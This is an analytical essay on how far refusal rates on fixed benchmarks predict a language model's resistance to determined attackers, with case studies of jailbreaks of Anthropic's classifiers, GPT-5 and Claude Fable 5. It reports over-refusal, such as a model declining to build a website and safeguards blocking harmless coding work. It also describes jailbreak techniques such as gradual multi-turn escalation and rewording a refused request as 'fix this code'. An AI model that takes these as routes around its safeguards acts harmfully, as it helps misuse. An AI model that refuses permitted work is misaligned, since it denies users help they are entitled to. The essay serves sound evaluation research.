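# What refusal rates on fixed test sets show about language models facing determined attackers

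## What does a refusal rate measure?

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a fixed test set that a language model declines to fulfil. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those whose answers could help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. Before release, they usually measure the refusal rate to check how well this training worked. They report the rate, sometimes under another name, in the model's system card, the document that presents test results at release. Customers and regulators take it as evidence that the model is safe.

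Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to stick to the requests in a fixed test set. They can reword a request after a refusal or copy a method that worked for somebody else. How relevant a refusal rate is to such attackers depends on exactly what the test counts, which is easiest to see by following one test through.

### One test from start to finish

AILuminate is a safety test for language models from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 1,200 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. The prompts were written with two kinds of user in mind, a naive one and one who knows the field and asks outright. Testers send each prompt to the model exactly as written, in English, with no follow-up. A second language model, the judge,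 reads the prompt and the answer and labels the answer "violating" or "non-violating". The score is the share of answers labelled non-violating, so a model that gives 12 violating answers out of 1,200 scores 99%.

All of that is simple except the judge. People cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so large tests now mostly use a language model to label them, and such judges make mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked five candidate judges against 921 items whose correct labels they knew. The one they chose labelled 17.1% of the violating answers as harmless and 29.7% of the harmless answers as violating. Those error rates come from answers to disguised prompts, which are probably harder to judge, but if they held for the plain test too, a model that misbehaved on 1% of prompts would appear to misbehave on about 30%. Goel and colleagues concede that this accuracy is too low for a finished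 benchmark. To compensate, they grade every model relative to a reference model scored by the same judge. This can make the ranking of models usable, but it doesn't correct the percentages.

A refusal rate can depend mostly on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaks, meaning ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards, on three small models that anyone can download. One of the jailbreaks relied on machine translation. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only searched for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language-model judge that also asked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The same models therefore had a refusal rate of either 4% or 97%. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final answers from one of the models, 31 were just the request translated back into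 English, so the phrase search was clearly wrong about this jailbreak. But no judge was the strictest on every jailbreak. One with a fictional frame had a success rate of zero according to a third judge, a purpose-trained classifier, and 37.3% according to the language-model judge. Whether a harmful answer would actually help anybody is a separate question.

The main tables in OpenAI's recent system cards mostly report the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, rather than the share of refusals. A reply that helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest therefore counts as a pass.

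### Where the prompts come from

Researchers often reuse the same few public lists. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, holds 520 requests written by a language model. Their quality is uneven. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* more carefully. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful "behaviours" by hand, 400 in text and 110 with images. They dropped or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

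Souly and colleagues made StrongREJECT, a list of 313 prompts in six categories. They included a prompt only if the latest models from the major developers already refused it, because they wanted to measure what a jailbreak adds. Those models therefore refuse close to 100% of the plain prompts by construction. Souly and colleagues also wanted prompts that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing the answers would put nobody at risk. This sensible precaution also excludes the hard-to-find knowledge that worries people most.

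Developers select in the opposite direction. A test that every model passes cannot show progress, so OpenAI now builds tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. On one such set, the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) range from 0.703 for gore to 0.957 for non-violent crime, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT examples that all its models had handled safely. Such pruning can lower a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. If a model fails on 20 prompts out of 1,000, and 900 of the 1,000 are prompts on which no model ever fails, it scores 98% on the full set and 80% after those 900 are removed.

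Comparisons between models need the same caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that automated attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models generated its fixed jailbreak prompts, so we would expect those models to score low. If the 59% comes from prompts generated this way, some of the gap reflects how they were generated. Half of the card's prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which is a fair check that the model had not merely learned to refuse one attacker's style of prompt.

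### Average-case and worst-case risk

None of this would matter much if the prompts were a fair sample of those the model will receive in use. Ordinary machine learning relies on that assumption. The developers of a spam filter, for example, collect emails, train the filter on most of them and hold back the rest so that the filter can't score well by memorizing the test emails. If the emails are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same source, the error rate on the held-out emails is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on future emails from that source. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise. This guarantee comes entirely from the sampling, so it holds even if nobody understands how the filter works.

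Safety testers hold out test data. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 of the HarmBench behaviours as a test set and forbid developers to tune on them, and MLCommons keeps its official prompts separate from its practice set. Random sampling is harder to achieve. Benchmark writers composed the requests from policies and their own sense of what is harmful, rather than drawing them at random from real requests, let alone real attacks.

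The difference can be put exactly. Let Q be the distribution from which the test prompts come, and let h(x) be a harm indicator, equal to 1 if the prompt x yields a harmful answer and 0 if it does not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this notation. Most models pick their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time, in which case h(x) is the probability of a harmful answer. The average-case risk is the expectation of h over Q:

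$$R_{\text{avg}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h(x)] = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x)$$

With i.i.d. prompts and an accurate judge, one minus the refusal rate estimates this quantity. Worst-case risk has no fixed Q. It starts from an attack budget B, a stated allowance of attempts, time, skill, money and access. Let A(B) be the set of attackers who can operate within that budget, and Q_a the distribution of prompts that attacker a settles on. Then

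$$R_{\text{worst}}(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_a}[h(x)]$$

Here is a small example. Harmful requests come in 100 styles of wording, and the test uses each style equally often. Model A always refuses 99 of the styles and always complies with the remaining one. Model B complies with a random 1% of requests whatever the style. Both have an average-case risk of 0.01, and both will show a refusal rate of about 99%. Now give attackers enough trial requests to work through all 100 styles. Against model A they find the gap, use nothing else from then on, and get a harmful answer every time, so the worst-case risk is 1. Against model B there is no style to prefer, and the rate per request stays at 0.01. (Asking model B the same thing over and over is another matter.)

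The outcome in that example depends heavily on the attacker's budget. An attacker with ten trial requests and no hints has a one-in-ten chance of finding model A's gap. An attacker who has read about the gap on a forum needs no trials, though the refusal rate is 99% in both cases.

OpenAI's card for Astra also includes a test that is closer to the second formula. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI calls the result a worst-case success rate. It covers only the attackers OpenAI built, so it gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case risk, and a better attacker would raise that bound.

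### The model and the system around it

A public chatbot consists of a model and the systems around it. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, such as refusal training, from system-level ones, such as filters on inputs and outputs. OpenAI describes its own defences as layers, starting with the model's refusals, followed by classifiers (separate AI systems that check for harmful content and can block it) and then detection of abuse after the fact.

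The refusal tests cover the first layer. OpenAI ran them for GPT-5.5 Instant "on the base model, without system-level safeguards", and the Astra card says its jailbreak section "only measures one layer". A poor score may therefore overstate how much disallowed content users can get. GPT-5.5 Instant scored significantly worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content (0.806 against 0.857), and OpenAI released it with an additional system-level safeguard to keep graphic material from users.

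The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic's two products as the same model "under the hood", except that Fable has classifiers on top. A refusal rate for the bare model would apply equally to both, although an attacker faces quite different obstacles in each. The refusal rate that users of the full product see can be very different from the bare model's. The testing company Vals AI reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026). On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, it refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through.

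### Refusing too much

Those were benchmark questions, sent to measure ability. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have a refusal rate of 100% and be useless. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a test made up only of harmful prompts can't detect it. Testers therefore keep separate lists of safe prompts that look risky, such as the 250 in XSTest, and developers report results for harmful and safe prompts together. Anthropic, for instance, reports Claude Opus 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests alongside its over-refusal rate on benign ones.

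Frequent refusals don't indicate that a model is well defended against harmful requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found essentially no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, and compliance with harmful ones. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and one Llama model declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". The sample is small, and several of the models almost never complied with harmful requests, so a correlation would be hard to detect. Even if there is none across models, making any one model stricter may well still make it less helpful.

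*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that tests of over-refusal score each prompt on its own. Like the tests they accompany, they therefore cannot show whether paraphrasing a prompt would change whether the model refuses.

### From "refused 99%" to "safe against misuse"

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 99% of harmful test prompts, and suppose also that the judge was accurate and the over-refusal rate was low. A reader concludes that the model is safe against misuse. Kaur gives three conditions for this kind of inference. The test must have enough prompts to reveal the failures that matter, the prompts must represent those the model will receive in use, and the refusals must extend beyond the exact wordings tested.

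Goel and colleagues partly tested that last condition by rewriting their 1,200 prompts with widely known jailbreaks and having the same judge score 39 models again. No model scored better, and 35 of the 39 fell by at least one grade on a five-grade scale. They still decline to call the result a risk assessment because, they argue, an attacker needs to succeed only once. The disputed inference is therefore from a model's average performance on prompts the testers chose to its most harmful response to prompts an attacker has yet to write.

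## Which models were reported robust and then bypassed within days?

Developers rarely say outright that a high refusal rate on a fixed test set means a model will withstand determined attackers. They publish favourable test results and release the system, and then outsiders attack it. This happened with Anthropic's 2025 classifier trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and in each case somebody reported a bypass within days. These three cases show what kinds of attack the earlier tests missed, but not how often well-tested models fail, because a model that nobody breaks doesn't make the news.

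### Anthropic's classifier trial, February 2025

A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden requests in a field, with little extra work for each. Anthropic worries about these more than about single lapses, because making something like a chemical weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. In February 2025 it published a defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), that adds two classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

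Two results, from different systems, supported the defence. The first was from a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that answered all ten. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts and 113 reports, nobody had obtained passing answers to all ten questions.

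One report had seemed to show a bypass, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) reach the user after the classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues blame the deployment rather than the classifiers and don't count the report. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker benefits from a failure in either part.

The result also depends on how success is defined. Nine reports described attacks that drew acceptable answers to seven or more of the ten questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on most of the target questions. The bounty may have produced nine by that definition. Sharma and colleagues argue that the scores overstate the attacks' success, because attackers gained points with very long answers or by asking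 a milder question. When they required full detail, no attack succeeded on more than five questions.

The prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They tested this version with synthetic attacks, not with people. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers.

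This was a good fixed test. Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, since those would have made the defence look better than it was. They included attacks designed to beat classifiers, and they held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. No single technique got answers to all ten of the test's questions.

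Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February, with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It announced the result itself, named the winners and paid out $55,000.

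The defence took more effort to break than "within days" suggests. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, about as much as the whole bounty had drawn in two months. Anthropic points out that the demonstration also helped attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in ordinary service. Still, one week of open competition produced a technique that got answers to every question, which the synthetic test had not.

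Cunningham and colleagues later paid testers to attack classifiers of the same two-part design and counted four jailbreaks that answered all the target questions at half detail or better, after an average of 27 hours of work. They then built a design that needed less compute. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that answered every question at that level. Expert attackers from outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort. So even a very large number of failed attempts mostly shows what those particular attackers could not do.

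### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made more modest claims about its robustness. It trained the model with a new safety method it called safe-completion, and in its own comparisons GPT-5 handled malicious prompts better than the earlier model o3. On StrongREJECT, GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported about 5,000 hours of red teaming by its own staff and outsiders.

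Within a day, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two security companies reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail, NeuralTrust after three messages and Tenable after four. Both approached the subject gradually instead of opening with the forbidden request, so a list of single prompts such as StrongREJECT would not have contained their attacks.

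GPT-5 should plainly refuse to give a recipe for a petrol bomb, and four messages are very few for an attack. Such a recipe is not hard to find elsewhere, though, and neither result is evidence that GPT-5 would have helped anybody with a more serious weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson did not contest the reports and said only that the company keeps improving its safeguards against exploits such as jailbreaks.

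The third group, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6%. Adding a basic safety instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) raised the score to 57.1%. SPLX's scenarios are also a chosen test set, so its very low score calls for as much caution as a developer's very high one. The reports from NeuralTrust and Tenable are stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that the model can be persuaded to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, because one successful conversation is enough to show this.

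### What Anthropic knew when it released Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic limited at launch to vetted partners because of its skill at breaking into software. In a test of writing attacks on a version of Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so preventing misuse depended heavily on its safeguards.

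Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes those for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces Opus 4.8 then answers instead. Anthropic wrote that jailbreaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and that it expected them to hold "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The evidence came from tests of very different kinds:

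| Test | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber requests in a single message, plain and with 30 public jailbreaks (unnamed outside partner) | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Not given | No compliance |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
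| Three outside red-teaming companies | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 20 hours for one company, more than a week for another | No universal jailbreak; several narrow ones |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single-message requests; some steps of longer attacks |

The testers in the first and last rows both sent harmful cyber requests in single messages to the final launch version. Thirty public jailbreaks failed, but a new one that UK AISI's staff wrote worked within hours. If Anthropic had published only the first result, readers would have seen an accurate refusal rate of 100% for that test, with and without jailbreaks.

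UK AISI's result was also limited. Its testers spent two more days extending the method to longer tasks, in which the model uses tools and acts over many steps. They sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps but could not reliably get a complete attack. The institute called these findings interim, and its testers were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model.

The bounty hours are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Most were spent attacking Opus 4.8, whose safeguards Anthropic describes as similar but not identical to Fable 5's, because a probe has to be fitted to each model. Participants had no access to the programming interface (API), which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic let its own automated attacker rewind because real attackers could. That attacker got Fable 5 to complete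 5% of a set of short and mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.

Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, under Fable-like safeguards, exploit a flaw in Firefox. The company needed five days just to adapt the method from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The other two companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of the tasks they attempted.

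A customer who compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by their ordinary refusal rates would not have learned that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse for cyberattacks. On Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% through the API, slightly less than the older Opus 4.8 at 97.46%. Most of those requests have nothing to do with hacking, so these scores don't contradict Fable 5's greater resistance to misuse for cyberattacks.

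The safeguards were strict. They flagged 407 of 410 exploit-writing runs when nobody was trying to evade them. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, security researchers complained on launch day that the safeguards also blocked harmless work, and one said that even a request to "write secure code" triggered them.

### The first public claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, an online pseudonym of someone with a record of jailbreaking AI models, said that Fable 5 had been jailbroken too. Pliny reported using several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

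Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information anyone could look up. It also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no case of someone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Anthropic argued that Pliny's method did not count as a jailbreak of the safety systems, because Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. It said the classifiers work separately and would still have blocked the most dangerous material.

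Screenshots can't settle the factual part of the dispute, and Anthropic, which has the usage records, has an interest in the outcome. The point about definitions is easier to judge, and it only partly helps Anthropic. If the classifiers were intact, Pliny had not shown that Fable 5 would help with a serious cyberattack. But Fable 5's new classifiers cover only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development. For requests involving psychological manipulation, the model's own willingness to refuse therefore matters much more. Refusal tests mostly measure that willingness. By describing it as a longstanding weakness of almost every model, Anthropic largely conceded that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model will hold up against a determined attacker.

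The security expert Bruce Schneier did not make this distinction. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

### Amazon's report and the export-control order

A separate finding had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way to get security information it was supposed to withhold. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding on a call with White House officials that had been arranged to discuss something else.

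Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening, three days after Fable 5 became public.

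Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, and she publicly described its contents. The researchers had given Fable 5 code with known security flaws. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the model's output, by hand, into scripts that test the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

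A refusal test would have counted Fable 5's response to the first request as a success. The score would not have shown that the model would do much the same work if asked to repair the code instead.

Moussouris, who said that Anthropic was not paying her, told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended" for defenders (quoted in Willison, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, Anthropic similarly said that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

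The government's reasoning is known mainly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in another model's because it could expose more dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

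Both sides could accept the same description of Amazon's test and still disagree about how well a small bypass predicts a large one. The evidence on what this bypass unlocked favours Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also disclosed, as Anthropic's first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so an attacker would have gained very little.

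Anthropic's position is weaker on whether the safeguards failed than on whether the failure was dangerous. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. Repairing simple or already identified flaws is benign and should be allowed. Finding flaws that other models can also find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often block as a precaution. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which they should block. Amazon's researchers obtained outputs in all three categories. Anthropic describes all of it as routine defensive work, which fits the patches and most of the flaws better than the exploit.

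### The repaired model

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to counter Amazon's technique and reported that the system now blocks it in over 99% of cases. It also said that researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards for testing before release.

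The 99% figure measures how often Anthropic's classifier recognized a known attack that it had been trained to recognize. That work was worth doing, since the technique was in the news and anyone could have copied it. But a high score was to be expected, and it gives little indication of how the system would handle the next harmless-looking request that happens to produce security information. Anthropic does not say how many different wordings it tried.

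Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong about the particular technique, but Anthropic confirms that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some of these false flags are hard to avoid because an attacker and a conscientious programmer can send the same request.

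Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had had access to the model for only three days by then, and the winning jailbreak in 2025 came on the sixth day.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI made a similar claim when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The stakes were at least as high, because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

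OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". The only figure OpenAI gave for this before the release was the rise in refusals on its cyber jailbreak tests, from 59% to 91.5%. The share of requests the model did not refuse therefore fell by a factor of nearly five. That is a large improvement even if, as seems likely, the prompts were unusually hard on older models.

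It is also a more careful claim than it may sound. A fixed set of prompts can support "more robust than its predecessor" reasonably well, provided the set doesn't favour either model, but it can't do the same for "hard to jailbreak". About one in twelve of these prompts still got past the model's refusals, though not necessarily past the classifiers and monitoring around it.

OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that none of them worked again, and ran its newest automated attackers against the model. The reruns check known attacks, as Anthropic's 99% figure does, while the automated attackers can find new ones. OpenAI mentions external jailbreak testing too, but the overview doesn't name the testers or give their hours and results. Readers therefore can't make the comparison that was so informative for Fable 5, between a clean score on old jailbreaks and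 a skilled team's few hours of work on a new one.

### How "robust" and "jailbroken" can both be accurate

The bypasses did not contradict most of the developers' literal statements. OpenAI never claimed that GPT-5 was immune to jailbreaks, and the reports from NeuralTrust and Tenable don't refute its comparison with o3. Amazon's report did not refute Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The exception was the 2025 demonstration, where somebody found what earlier testers had looked for and missed, though Anthropic had warned that this might happen. In the other cases, the bypasses disproved the broader conclusion people had drawn, that the model would refuse everything it was supposed to refuse.

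The two words make claims of different strength, which a little notation makes clear. Let X be the set of forbidden requests in some field, and let h(a, x) be the harm indicator again, now for request x sent with attack method a. The share of the field that a method unlocks is

$$U(a) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} h(a,x)$$

A developer who reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak means that U(a) stayed well below 1 for every method tried, whereas a researcher can report a jailbreak after finding just one method and one request for which h(a, x) = 1. Suppose there are ten forbidden requests and ten known methods, each unlocking a different request. No method has a U(a) above 0.1, so the developer is right that none is universal, but an attacker who knows all ten methods can get answers to all ten requests.

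How much this matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants a single recipe needs only one method that produces it. Without a universal jailbreak, someone attempting a long technical project would have to find a new method at each stage and would probably attract attention. Anthropic's emphasis on universal jailbreaks therefore makes sense for long projects but offers little reassurance about single recipes.

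People also disagree about what h should count. Anthropic now separates minor jailbreaks, which only reach things the classifiers block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones, and has proposed a severity scale. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. Amazon's researchers considered a model bypassed if it refused a task in one wording and did it in another, which is consistent with Anthropic's classification.

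A developer can also change what it allows after a bypass. Claude Opus 5, a later model, has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic now permits it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also permits this in Fable 5.1. A user can openly ask Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 for most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 only by rewording their request.

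## What does a clean result on a fixed test set establish?

Attackers choose their own prompts, so it is far too generous to assume that all future harmful requests will come from the same source as the test prompts. We make that assumption for now to ask how much a good score would prove if nothing else were wrong with the test.

The best possible score is a clean run, in which the model gives no harmful answer to any prompt. The model's harm rate, the probability that a prompt from the same source as the test prompts yields a harmful answer, may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

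### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate and n the number of prompts, each drawn independently. The model gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, so it gets through all n with probability (1 − p)^n. At a harm rate of 1%, that comes to 37% for 100 prompts and 0.5% for 520. By convention, statisticians stop putting a result down to luck when its probability falls below 5%. The highest harm rate still compatible with a clean run therefore solves

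$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The rule is now routine in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials.

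The 95% means that if the harm rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what was known beforehand. The 0.57% is an upper bound, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate of 0.15%, though nobody had reason to think the new one was worse. Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's record and estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022%. A developer could likewise start from the record of a model's predecessor, but would have to argue that the two models are alike.

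If the model gave some harmful answers, the Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the rule of three. For k harmful answers, it is the harm rate at which k or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With k = 0, this reduces to the equation above. One harmful answer in 520 raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%, and 12 harmful answers in 1,200, a score of 99%, give a bound of about 1.6%. These bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the clean run would be 0.71%, so a developer should say which kind it is reporting.

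The more familiar error bars fail at a score of 100%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every test score, which for pass-or-fail questions is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of questions. That is good advice for most tests, but for a perfect score the formula gives zero, as if there were no uncertainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned doctors that such approximations cannot be applied when no adverse events occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even the exact method's lower bound on the rate of harmful answers is always zero when the test finds none, so a clean run cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that seldom does.

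### What can loosen the bound

Developers often test many versions of a model before they release one. Suppose 14 versions each have a harm rate of 0.57%, and a developer tests each on 520 fresh prompts. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one has a clean run is about 51%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its score, the bound no longer holds at 95%. Fixing the failures and running the same prompts again is worse, because the prompts have then helped to shape the model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way of writing instructions for AI systems that screen prompts. It divides its data into three parts so that the examples used to write candidate instructions never count towards the bound.

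A clean result also bounds the rate for each kind of harm less tightly than the overall rate. On the 1,200 prompts of the MLCommons test, a clean run would bound the overall harm rate at 0.25%. If the test's twelve hazards have 100 prompts each, the bound for any one of them is 2.95%, or about one in 34, which is the figure a reader concerned mainly with weapons needs.

Then there is the judge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before believing a report that there were none. With language models, the answer depends on how often the judge recognizes harm. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write the share of answers that a judge flags as

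$$R_J = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,R_M$$

where R_M is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A clean run bounds only R_J. If the judge catches 83% of harmful answers, as the one that Goel and colleagues chose did in its check, the bound on the true harm rate rises from 0.57% to 0.69%.

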